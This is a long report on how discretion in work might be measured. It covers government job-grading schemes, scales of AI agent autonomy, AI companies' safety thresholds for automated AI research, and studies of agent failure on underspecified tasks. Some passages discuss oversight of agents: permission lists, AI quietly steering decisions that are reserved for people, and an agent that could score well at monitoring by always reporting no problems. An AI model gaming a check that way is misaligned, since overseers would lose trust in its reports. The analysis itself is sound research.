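Agencies use the supervision score to predict how much attention an employee will need. In guidance on grading team leaders, the Department of Defense (2025) calls it "a good indicator" of an employee's independence and expects people with higher scores to take up less of the leader's time. This is an administrative rule of thumb, though, and no one seems to have measured how much time leaders actually spend.

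### How the government grades research posts

OPM's *Research Grade Evaluation Guide* (2006) is a separate standard for scientists from GS-11 to GS-15. Before using it, an agency must decide whether a post is research or development. Development problems are "defined in advance or assigned" and have "predictable outcomes or measurable results", while research leaves "relative freedom to explore promising areas" and its results are hard to define beforehand. By this test, most tasks in METR's earlier suites would count as development, because METR fixed the goal and a program scored the result.

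The guide has four factors with five levels each, A to E. OPM describes only A, C and E. Work that exceeds one description without fully meeting the next gets the level in between.

| Factor | Level A | Level C | Level E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assignment (2 to 10 points) | Readily definable objectives, fairly conventional techniques | Problems that are difficult to define, in a series of related studies | Exceptionally difficult problems that need novel or complex techniques |
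| Supervisory controls (2 to 10) | The supervisor assigns specific problems | The researcher selects projects within a broad area | The supervisor approves staff, money and facilities, and gives scientific advice |
| Guidelines and originality (2 to 10) | Existing theories and methods generally apply | The literature has critical gaps or contradictions, or is largely absent | Almost no relevant guidelines exist |
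| Contributions, impact and stature (4 to 20) | Papers that fill narrow gaps | Recognition as a significant contributor | Work that other researchers must take note of |

One of the clearest differences between levels is who can stop a project. At level A of supervisory controls, only the supervisor or someone more senior can end a study, shift its emphasis or alter its plan. At level C, they have the final say only on projects "involving substantial research investments", and ordinarily follow the researcher's recommendations. At level E, management accepts the researcher's findings as technically authoritative. OPM also warns raters not to confuse supervision with consultation, since a scientist who asks colleagues for advice every day may still be working independently.

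The guide differs from Jaques's method in two relevant ways. Raters score a researcher's typical assignments and disregard unusual ones, so a single long project can't determine the result. The score also doesn't have to follow rank, and rank may explain much of the link between time span and pay. A researcher with no subordinates can reach GS-15, and OPM allows researchers to have the same grade as their supervisor or, in rare cases, a higher one.

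But the guide grades the job and the person together. Under what OPM calls the "person-in-job" concept, research work tends to expand to match the abilities of whoever does it, so the grade should reflect both. This is reasonable for setting pay but a drawback for measuring what an assignment demands, because a high score could mean that the assignment was open from the start or that an unusually able scientist made it so. The fourth factor, which carries 40% of the maximum points, is mostly about the scientist's record and reputation.

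### Grading a food scientist

In November 2007, a panel at the Agricultural Research Service graded the post of a food technologist who built models to predict how bacteria grow on poultry. The panel, made up of six scientists from other fields and a human resources specialist, put the post at GS-13. The technologist appealed, arguing that the panel had given him too little credit for originality, and OPM agreed in its *Classification Appeal Decision* (2009).

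| Factor | Panel | OPM |
|---|---|---|
| Research assignment | D, 8 points | D, 8 points |
| Supervisory controls | D, 8 points | D, 8 points |
| Guidelines and originality | C, 6 points | D, 8 points |
| Contributions, impact and stature | C, 12 points | C, 12 points |
| Total | 34 points, GS-13 | 36 points, GS-14 |

OPM interviewed the technologist's supervisor and 14 scientists who knew his research. He was the first to develop and validate models of how *Salmonella* grows in real food from a low starting density. He used a naturally occurring strain that resists several antibiotics, which let him count it among other microbes. His work moved the field away from models based on laboratory broth.

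OPM rated his originality between levels C and E because it found that he met only two of the three criteria for E. He had added substantially to existing methods and influenced his field, but had not discovered "complex theory or methodology".

The panel and OPM mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about which level they deserved. The panel's own report had described the literature on important parts of his problem as nonexistent, which is close to the wording of level E. One level on one factor was enough to change the grade, because 34 points is the top of the GS-13 range and 36 is the bottom of GS-14.

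The extra points also partly rewarded results. One of the originality criteria is that the research "markedly influence the scientific field or society", and OPM gave him credit for helping the poultry industry. A scientist with as much freedom whose idea had failed would have scored lower. The supervision factor doesn't reward results. The panel, the technologist and OPM all accepted level D for it, but since nobody contested that score, this is only weak evidence that raters can agree on the factor.

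### Do graders agree?

The best figures come from GAO's 1995 study. A contractor turned the nine factors of the Factor Evaluation System into a questionnaire and got answers from 1,639 pairs of employees and supervisors. The contractor also did desk audits of 78 of the jobs. Grades based on the average of the employee's and supervisor's answers had a correlation of 0.80 with the audit grades, so each accounted for about 64% of the variation in the other.

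The two methods agree fairly well, but the jobs ranged widely, which makes a high correlation easier to get. GAO would not vouch for the questionnaire within a single occupation or for an individual job. The correlation also covers only the overall grade, so it doesn't show how well raters agree about supervision or guidelines.

GAO gives the full answers of one employee and their supervisor. The employee's answers came to 1,130 points (GS-6) and the supervisor's to 805 (GS-4). Both chose level 2 for supervisory controls, but they differed by one level on guidelines and two on complexity. One pair can't show how common such gaps are, but these two people knew the job best.

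The research guide has less evidence behind it. Agencies tried out a draft in 2006 and reported no significant effect on grades compared with the old guide, but that doesn't show that two panels would grade the same scientist alike. Some agencies said the short descriptions of the levels were difficult to apply. OPM recommends that panels build consensus, which probably improves the final grade but hides how much the members disagreed at the start.

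Little new research is likely to fill these gaps. *Mapping the Literature on Job Evaluation* (van de Glind, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 199 publications and found hardly any recent work on reliability or validity, and no large study of whether job descriptions match the work people do. The very high agreement that Laner and colleagues cited from the 1940s was for total scores, so it may not hold for a single factor applied to research.

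### Freedom to act in the Hay method

Edward Hay and Dale Purves developed the best-known commercial scheme around 1950. Many companies and public employers use it, including the State of Oregon, which uses it to rank job classes. A trained committee scores each job on know-how, problem solving and accountability, using charts where each value is about 15% higher than the last. Hay thought this was roughly the smallest difference that raters could reliably notice.

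Hay's method rates "freedom to act" as part of accountability. The levels run from jobs in which instructions or close supervision prescribe nearly everything to those with only broad guidance from the top of the organisation. Problem solving has a related scale for how far rules and precedents limit a person's thinking. Because the method rates freedom to think separately from freedom to act, its charts can describe a policy analyst who may have to work out what to recommend on an entirely open question but can't decide anything.

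The main drawback for research is that the accountability chart combines freedom to act with a job's impact and the amount of money it affects. A researcher who studies an open question on a small budget will get fewer points than a manager with the same freedom and a large budget. Like the federal panels, the committee normally records one agreed score, so its files can't be used to measure how closely independent raters would agree. Van de Glind and colleagues found no published handbooks from the commercial firms that own many of these schemes, which makes outside testing even harder.

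### Asking workers about their autonomy

Psychologists who study motivation usually measure discretion by asking the people doing the work. Hackman and Oldham's Job Diagnostic Survey (1975) has three questions about autonomy, including one about how far the job lets people decide for themselves how to do it, all answered on seven-point scales. In the original sample of 658 employees in 62 jobs, the autonomy scale's internal consistency (how closely the answers to its questions go together, with a maximum of 1) was 0.66, which is rather low.

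Hackman and Oldham also had supervisors and outside observers rate the jobs. Across the survey's scales, employees' ratings typically correlated at about 0.5 with supervisors' ratings and 0.6 with observers'. The three groups clearly agreed to some extent, but not closely enough for one person's rating to replace another's.

Morgeson and Humphrey's Work Design Questionnaire (2006) has separate autonomy scales for scheduling work, making decisions and choosing methods. Workers rate how far they agree with each statement on a five-point scale. The scales were more internally consistent than the older survey's, with values above 0.8 among 540 people in 243 jobs. Internal consistency doesn't establish inter-rater reliability, since someone who overestimates their freedom may do so on every question.

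Separating methods from schedules is useful for research, where a supervisor may fix one and leave the other open. But none of the three scales covers who chooses the goal. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, comes closer. One of its questions is how much freedom workers have to make decisions without supervision. Another, on structured work, is how far workers determine their own tasks, priorities and goals. Both have five possible answers, and workers in each occupation provide most of the ratings.

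O*NET publishes the average rating for each occupation. Averaging cancels out some individual error, but it also gives every research scientist in an occupation the same score, whether they run a laboratory or follow someone else's protocol. The standard errors in the database measure how precisely the sample estimates each average, but not whether two people would rate the same job alike.

A more basic limitation of all these questionnaires is that they measure how much freedom workers feel they have, which depends on what they are used to. A scientist who moves from a university to a company may report little autonomy in a job that a former factory chemist finds very free. Workers can also have freedom without facing difficult choices. For example, a technician may be allowed to use any method when only one is sensible.

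### Counting the parts of a task

Wood's theory, which a study of AI agents has since borrowed, applies to tasks instead of roles and doesn't depend on anyone's impression. It divides complexity into three parts. Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts a task requires and how many pieces of information each uses. Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts must fit together, for instance in order and timing. Dynamic complexity depends on how much these requirements change during the task.

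If a task has *n* distinct acts and act *i* uses *wᵢ* pieces of information, its component complexity is, in the simplest case,

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*

Suppose an ablation takes four acts: change a setting, start the run, check that it finished and save the loss curve. If each act uses two pieces of information, the component complexity is 8. The last three acts must each wait for the one before, which adds coordinative complexity. If the company replaces its computing system halfway through, the required acts change, which adds dynamic complexity. Running five ablations instead of one takes longer but hardly changes the component complexity, because the acts are the same, so Wood's measure is quite different from human time.

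Complexity is also different from discretion. Assembling a jet engine from a manual involves thousands of acts in a strict order, so it is extremely complex but leaves little to decide. The measure has a worse problem with the open request to find out why training is unstable, because nobody can count the required acts until someone has chosen an approach, and choosing it is most of the work. One researcher might find the answer by reading the training data for an afternoon, while another might need 30 experiments. Wood's 1986 paper was theoretical and reported no test of whether two analysts would get the same counts.

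### Pay, titles and other biases

People who rate jobs usually know what the jobs pay, and this affects their scores. In an experiment by Schwab and Grams (1985), pay specialists gave a job more points when they believed its current pay was higher. The scores did not clearly depend on whether mostly men or mostly women held the job. Smith and colleagues (1989) found that the same work also tended to score higher under a more impressive title. A rater may therefore see more independence in a job description titled "principal scientist" than in the same description titled "research assistant".

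A scheme's design can build in the same bias. Van de Glind and colleagues describe the sociologist Ronnie Steinberg's argument that designers of many schemes choose factors and weights to reproduce existing pay. Such schemes may then count authority and responsibility twice, especially in managers' jobs, and overlook skills common in jobs that women usually hold. A scheme designed this way will correlate well with pay whatever it measures, so the correlation is weak evidence of its validity. Felt-fair pay has a similar weakness as evidence for time span.

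GAO's results fit part of this account. In occupations where at least 70% of workers were women, the odds that a job's official grade was too low by the questionnaire's measure, rather than correct, were 1.77 times as high as in other occupations (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.35). GAO couldn't identify the cause, and OPM objected that employees who didn't know the system's rules had answered the questions out of context.

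Another result is more relevant to research, which is mostly senior work. With each step up in grade, the odds that the official grade was higher than the questionnaire's, rather than equal to it, rose by a factor of 1.64. Either agencies grade senior jobs generously or the questionnaire misses some of what those jobs require, and the data can't show which. Experts GAO consulted suggested that high private-sector wages had pushed up the grades of computer specialists. If so, those grades partly reflected how hard it was to hire programmers. Grades at an AI company that pays researchers millions of dollars could easily be affected in the same way.

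Job descriptions are also easy to inflate. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that a cleverly written description can get a job a higher grade than the same work would receive elsewhere. According to GAO's *Human Capital* (2014), OPM had not reviewed any agency's classification programme since the 1980s. Appeals don't make up for the missing reviews, because few federal employees file them (240 of 2.1 million in 1988) and those who think their grade is too high have no reason to.

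The federal system is changing. Hinton (2026), in *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series*, set out a plan for OPM to publish updated standards through September 2027. Under OPM's *Competency Based Policy (NEW POLICY)*, agencies will pay more attention to the capabilities a job requires, so future grades could be less informative about how closely someone supervises the work.

### Which measure suits research best?

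| Measure | What it rates | Who rates it, and in what unit | Evidence on reliability | Fit to research work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Evaluation System | Supervision, guidelines and complexity of a role | Classifier; five or six levels per factor | 0.80 between questionnaire and audit, for whole grades | Good on who sets goals and methods; complexity includes difficulty |
| Research Grade Evaluation Guide | A research role together with its holder | Panel; five levels per factor | One documented case of a one-level disagreement | Closest in wording, but reputation carries 40% of the points |
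| Hay's freedom to act | Limits on a role's decisions | Trained committee; steps on a chart | Agreed scores hide disagreement | Fair; accountability also depends on money |
| Job Diagnostic Survey | Autonomy a worker reports | Worker, sometimes supervisor or observer; 1 to 7 | About 0.5 to 0.6 between kinds of rater | Limited; asks mainly about method |
| Work Design Questionnaire | Autonomy over schedule, decisions and methods | Worker; 1 to 5 | Internal consistency above 0.8 | Separates useful parts but leaves out goals |
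| O*NET items | Average freedom in an occupation | Mostly workers; 1 to 5 | Standard errors for the averages | Covers goals, but too coarse for single posts |
| Wood's task complexity | Acts, their coordination and change | Analyst; counts | Untested in the original paper | Poor for open questions |

The supervision factor of the research guide is the most promising of these. Its levels depend on facts that someone could check, such as who picks the problem, who can change the plan and what the supervisor reviews at the end. It was also written for work whose results are hard to define in advance. Unlike time span, it has no natural unit, but even a rough ordinal scale would distinguish the two engineers.

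The factor still describes a scientist's usual position, so a rater would need to adapt its levels to score a single assignment. It also measures the freedom a supervisor grants, which may be more or less than the work needs. A supervisor can leave a routine analysis to a trusted colleague, or insist on approving every step of a study that nobody knows how to do.

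## Do existing scales of AI autonomy already measure discretion?

The developer of an AI agent decides how much freedom to grant it, as a supervisor does for a scientist. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys existing scales of agent autonomy and sorts them by whether their levels depend on how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. AI companies also use job titles, such as research intern, as goals and safety thresholds.

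The two requests about unstable training are a simple test of whether any of these scales measures discretion. On a scale that does, "run these five ablations" should rank far below "find out why training is unstable".

### What the user still does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. To show that this is a design choice, they imagine an agent operating at five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and computer. At each level, the user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

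| Level | User's role | How they handle the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the planning and the tasks; the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like a password or a yes to its chosen report format |
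| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its log or switch it off |

A very capable agent has little autonomy on this scale if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its tasks are simple. For example, Feng and colleagues count an agent as highly autonomous when it can use only a calculator but works through sums in the background without supervision.

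By the same logic, an agent that runs the five ablations alone is at level 5, and so is an agent that investigates the instability alone. The levels describe how a user and an agent divide the decisions, but not how many decisions there are. An agent that makes both choices in a routine task therefore ranks above one that makes 90 of the 100 choices in an open investigation and consults its user about the rest.

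The formal division of decisions can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged user at level 4 may approve actions without much thought. They also compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that could do the same after one simple approval. In a safety test without a user, only the level 5 agent would succeed, although the two pose similar risks.

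Other scales of this kind have the same gap. The OECD's, as Lassiter and Bent describe it, has four steps, from systems that only recommend actions to systems that act with no human involvement, so it measures only authority. Morris and colleagues (2023) named their levels after the AI's role, so "consultant" means the AI on their scale but the human user on Feng and colleagues'.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the levels used for self-driving cars. At their lowest level, an agent can do a single task, and the person in charge oversees everything else. At the highest, it can do all tasks without oversight. The scale combines capability with authority, so an agent that could do every task but whose company checks all of its work has no obvious place on it.

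*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, assesses agents without running them. It scores the orchestration code, the program that controls how an AI system runs, for the agent's impact and the oversight it receives. The paper demonstrates the method on applications built with the AutoGen framework. Reading code is safe and takes few resources, and it can reveal whether a program pauses for approval. Feng and colleagues accept the method as a first check but object that it misses how users and agents actually interact. It also can't determine how much judgment a future request will need.

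### How much help does the agent need?

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a required rate, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches the required rate. If that rate were 80%, an agent that scored 60% alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice would be at level 3.

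This procedure measures a capability, how little help an agent needs to succeed, while the definition it accompanies concerns the developer's design. An agent could therefore move up a level with no change in design if it were given a better model or easier tasks.

The change is an improvement for measuring discretion, though. A log of the help an agent needed would show which decisions it could not make well alone. The result would still depend on the tasks. If a benchmark were full of requests like the five ablations, many agents would reach level 5 without showing any research judgment.

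### The most complex task an agent can complete

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, treat autonomy as a capability from the start. They define it as the highest task complexity at which an agent succeeds at a chosen rate without human help. If SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the chosen rate, then

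autonomy = max{*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Suppose *H* is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks with complexity 1, 88% with complexity 2, 81% with complexity 3 and 70% with complexity 4. Its autonomy is 3.

Wang and colleagues measure complexity from recordings of what agents did, down to single clicks. An automated procedure groups the clicks into steps that each have a goal, and groups those steps into larger ones. In one example, the steps "adjust title fonts and sizes" and "switch between colour themes" both belong to the larger step "edit layout and theme". A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. Each larger step also counts as a task, so one recording yields tasks of many sizes.

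Wang and colleagues reject human time as a measure because it depends on both what a task demands and the ability of the people doing it. The gap between METR's contractors and its own staff supports this objection. They also reject counting raw actions, because one agent may need ten clicks where another types a single command. Grouping actions by purpose removes some of that difference.

It can't remove differences in approach, which also make Wood's counts unreliable for open questions. If one agent finds the cause of unstable training in four steps and another needs 40, the request counts as ten times as complex for the agent with the worse plan. The measure therefore depends on which agents do the task, just as human time depends on which people do it.

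A language model was used to check the step counts by comparing pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels of complexity. It rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the ordering, but the ratings were based on how many steps a person would expect each task to take. Nobody checked whether tasks at higher levels left more to decide.

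The results varied by type of work:

- In software engineering, where agents did best, success still fell sharply as complexity rose.
- Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of six or less, so the recordings reveal little about harder work.
- Agents did well on self-contained reasoning and producing output. They struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

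The last result fits the definition poorly, because the definition works best if success falls steadily with complexity. If the invented agent also succeeded on 83% of tasks with complexity 6, its autonomy would be 6, despite its failures at complexity 4. Wang and colleagues require success to exceed the threshold "with statistical confidence", which would rule out some lucky results but not a real drop in success at intermediate complexity.

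More fundamentally, counting steps doesn't measure how many choices a task leaves to the agent. Of the three parts of complexity in Wood's theory, Wang and colleagues mostly measure the number of distinct steps, because the other two are hard to estimate from task descriptions. A seven-month list of experiments could easily have more steps than an open question, even though it leaves less to decide. If an agent is unlikely to complete a whole task, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into simpler ones, so that "implement a reinforcement algorithm" becomes "implement rollout loop" and other pieces. The agent then succeeds more often partly because someone else, or another language model, has decided how to divide the work, and the scale doesn't count that decision.

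In the same study, Wang and colleagues surveyed 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and found that they overwhelmingly test computing and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of managers' work is digital. The researchers think the imbalance arises because benchmark designers favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. That kind of work leaves the least discretion, so a better scale would need new tasks as well.

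### Job titles as goals

A job title seems to avoid these problems, because most people know roughly how much a company lets an intern decide. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

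The definition of the intern separately covers task length (a few days), specification (well defined) and authority (under human direction). It is unusual in mentioning specification. The five ablations clearly count as an intern's work, and the open request probably doesn't. OpenAI also lists what people still do, including setting priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Most of these are matters of research judgment.

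The step from intern to researcher is therefore largely an increase in discretion, but OpenAI's description of the researcher doesn't include a way to measure discretion. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents do three days' work for every day OpenAI's human researchers work. That figure measures the amount of work, and it would rise just as fast if every agent were following a list of instructions.

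### Job titles as safety thresholds

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which list capabilities that would require stronger precautions. One of these is automated AI research, which two companies originally defined by a job role.

| Company | Threshold that named a role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automating entry-level AI research work (March 2025) | AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities; version 3.4 in force since July 2026 |
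| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant (April 2025) | Under revision, with no replacement published |
| Google DeepMind | – | Critical levels for machine-learning research; version 3.1 in force since April 2026 |

Anthropic found its role-based threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this conclusion was getting harder to reach and needed more subjective judgments than it wanted. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the new threshold was AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

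Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. The difference matters because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic has since updated the policy three more times.

The new threshold measures the rate of AI progress, which is what a society worried about rapid progress most wants to know, and it doesn't require anyone to define an entry-level researcher. But it doesn't measure discretion, because agents could double that rate by running huge numbers of experiments that people had specified in detail.

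It has not removed the need for subjective judgment either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this decision relied on the company's overall progress and on "what we expect from future models". Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

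OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks "AI Self-improvement" as one of three areas of risk. Its "High" threshold refers to a mid-career engineer and compares the model's help with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. This fixed baseline is useful because the work of a mid-career engineer changes as agents take over parts of it. But a highly skilled assistant can still leave every important decision to the researcher. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may change.

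The framework's higher threshold, "Critical", includes a fivefold acceleration of progress lasting several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold comes too late, depends on OpenAI's own assessment and is impossible to measure as written. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That would be easier to check, but it would bring back all the difficulties of measuring by task length, including the question of how much management the agent needs along the way.

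Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has its own critical capability levels for machine-learning research. The September 2025 version recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The April 2026 version groups these levels with the risk of misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

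### What would show that an agent fills a role?

Test scores on separate tasks would not be enough, because a junior researcher also has to put assignments in order, notice when one rests on a mistake and know when to ask for help. Stronger evidence would come from giving an agent the job for several months, with the same assignments, background information and meetings as human recruits. The company could then compare how often managers had to clarify an assignment, redirect it or redo the work for the agent and for the recruits.

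It could also track what managers assign next. A successful recruit usually gets increasingly open-ended assignments. If managers kept giving the agent detailed instructions while its human colleagues moved on to choosing their own methods, the agent would be doing an entry-level researcher's tasks without filling the role. Managers might withhold open-ended assignments out of habit or because of company rules, so some agents would need to receive them regardless.

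Surveying staff takes less work but gives weaker evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked employees whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Each employee's answer depends on what they think a junior researcher does. The paper adds that people may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, which would hide some of the automation.

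### Metrics from inside AI companies

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how far AI has automated research at AI companies, and with what effects. Many are indirect. For example, a company that automates its research should spend a growing share of its budget on computing, but training larger models might also raise that share. The number of researchers is just as ambiguous, because it could rise before full automation if AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

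Three of the metrics concern decisions more directly. One is a list of the actions that agents may take, such as launching a training run or changing production code, and the human approval each requires. The list shows only agents' formal authority, since managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. Software that tracked how researchers spend their time could show whether they were moving from designing experiments to reviewing AI output.

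A survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring discretion. When a company decides to launch a training run, divide computing power between teams or deploy a model, it would ask the people involved what AI contributed. They might say that AI supplied the options, analysed the data, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. If that last answer became common, AI would in effect be making decisions that the permission list still reserved for people.

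However, researchers answering the survey might understate AI's influence to protect their reputations, and companies would be reluctant to publish the results. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good, so a company that accepted poor advice would appear as automated as one that accepted excellent advice.

Chan and colleagues also explain why metrics of total automation could miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all research tasks while people still set the direction. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one of which people spend choosing what to study. If agents did the other nine weeks' work instantly, they would have automated 90% of the project and made it ten times as fast. Letting agents choose what to study would add only ten percentage points to the automated share, but would remove the human step that limits the project's speed.

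Employees of the technology group G42 propose a composite score for how deeply an organisation uses AI in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). They rate autonomy separately from task complexity, by how many turns an agent takes without its user and how many hours it actively runs. An agent that works through a list for 20 hours therefore gets a higher autonomy rating than one that answers an open question in one hour. The highest tier of complexity is "agentic" work, so the score counts autonomy twice. The score also rises with the user's rank, by a factor of 7 for a chief executive and 50 for a "sovereign ruler". Rajah and colleagues illustrate it only with invented data.

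### Authority, capability and the two requests

| Scale | What raises the score | What it measures | Does it separate the two requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Less involvement by the user | Authority | No |
| Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation | Success with less help | Capability | Only if the tasks vary in openness |
| Stein and colleagues' code scores | More impact, less oversight | Authority, with possible impact | No |
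| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | More tasks, less oversight | Both, mixed | No |
| Wang and colleagues' autonomy | Success on tasks with more steps | Capability | Not reliably |
| OpenAI's research intern | Meeting a description | Both, mixed | Yes, but only as "well defined" or not |
| Anthropic's current threshold | Faster progress in AI | An outcome | No |
| Chan and colleagues' permission lists | More actions without approval | Authority | No |
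| Chan and colleagues' decision survey | More AI influence on major decisions | Use in practice | Only for the decisions it covers |

An agent's rating on a scale that mixes authority with capability can change even if the agent doesn't. A company that stopped checking its agents' work would move them up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale without making them any better at research. Under OpenAI's definition, a system could develop excellent research judgment and still count as an intern because people direct it. The definition's phrase "well defined" identifies the right property of the task but has no levels, so it can't be used to measure an agent's progress from running a list of experiments to deciding which experiments are worth running.

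## Do agents fail more when a task demands more judgment?

A scale of discretion would add information beyond task length only if agents failed more often on open-ended tasks than on well-specified tasks of the same length. The most direct test would be to give agents pairs of tasks that take humans the same amount of time, such as the five ablations and the open request about unstable training, and compare success rates on the two. Most of the existing evidence comes from studies with other aims, and in several of them the tasks that need more judgment are also longer or harder.

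### Removing detail from the same task

One approach is to keep a task the same and cut information from its instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vaguer summary, mostly by dropping code snippets and error messages. Agents got the full issue, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions. In all three conditions, an agent succeeded if its finished code passed the same tests.

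Every model did best with the full issue and worst with the summary alone. Letting agents ask questions raised their success rates by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 benefited most from the answers, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own full-issue rate.

No model asked questions unless its prompt told it to, and most had trouble telling complete issues from incomplete ones, though Sonnet 4 did so correctly 89% of the time. Knowing when to ask is part of the judgment a manager expects from a recruit, so these results are some evidence of poor judgment. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be better.

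The drop in success is weaker evidence, because missing information isn't the same as discretion. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified issue as one that lacks information an expert would need to solve it. An agent that has only the summary must guess facts the user already knows, whereas a researcher with discretion has to make choices nobody has made yet, and more than one of them might be acceptable.

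*Asking What Matters* (2026) supports this distinction. It analysed 700 underspecified software tasks using Shapley values, which credit each piece of information with its average contribution across all possible combinations. Details of the error had the strongest association with success, followed by implementation details and the computing environment. Abstract statements of the goal contributed less. This suggests that agents mostly lacked facts rather than direction. But the goal of a bug report is usually obvious, so the result may not apply to research, where the goal can be the hardest part to settle.

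A person would probably also take longer to fix an issue with a shortened description, because they would have to reproduce the bug first. Claude Sonnet 4 similarly explored the code at length and tried several fixes when given the summaries, which made the runs so expensive that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the 500. Some of the drop in success might therefore come from the tasks being longer, rather than from their demanding more judgment.

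### OpenAI's success rates by type of work

In its report of November 2026, OpenAI looked at where its coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
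|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended even more on the type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although serving tasks may take longer. In October, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.46 from the shorter band of tasks to the longer one, which is roughly a doubling of length. The gap between monitoring and serving code is 2.42, or more than five such doublings. For length alone to account for it, serving tasks would have to take people about 40 times as long as monitoring tasks, or about 11 times as long using the steeper decline in March. These figures are rough because the two bands may contain different mixtures of work, but the type of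 work clearly seems to matter.

Discretion doesn't look like the explanation either. Serving code normally has a tight specification, because the model's answers must stay correct and their speed is easy to measure. An engineer can choose how to meet that specification but has little say in what counts as success. Someone monitoring a training run has to decide whether an odd jump in the loss is worth reporting, which arguably takes more judgment. If discretion were the main cause of failure, agents should do better at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs.

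Difficulty is a more likely cause. Serving code has to work with a lot of existing software and hardware, and one mistake can spoil the result. Monitoring is also easier to get right by default. If nothing goes wrong in three-quarters of the monitored periods, an agent that always reports no problems would be right 75% of the time.

OpenAI's figures also cover only the work that its employees chose to give to agents. OpenAI said in September that people there still decide which ideas to pursue. If researchers keep the most open-ended work for themselves, the success rates include few of the tasks that would show an effect of discretion.

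Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The employees probably specify their tasks less fully than METR does, but their tasks are also harder, so this comparison can't separate the effect of discretion from that of difficulty.

### Short tasks that need judgment

Another way to rule out length as the cause of failure is to give agents short tasks that demand difficult judgments. METR's November update included two tests of judgment, one probably long and the other probably short.

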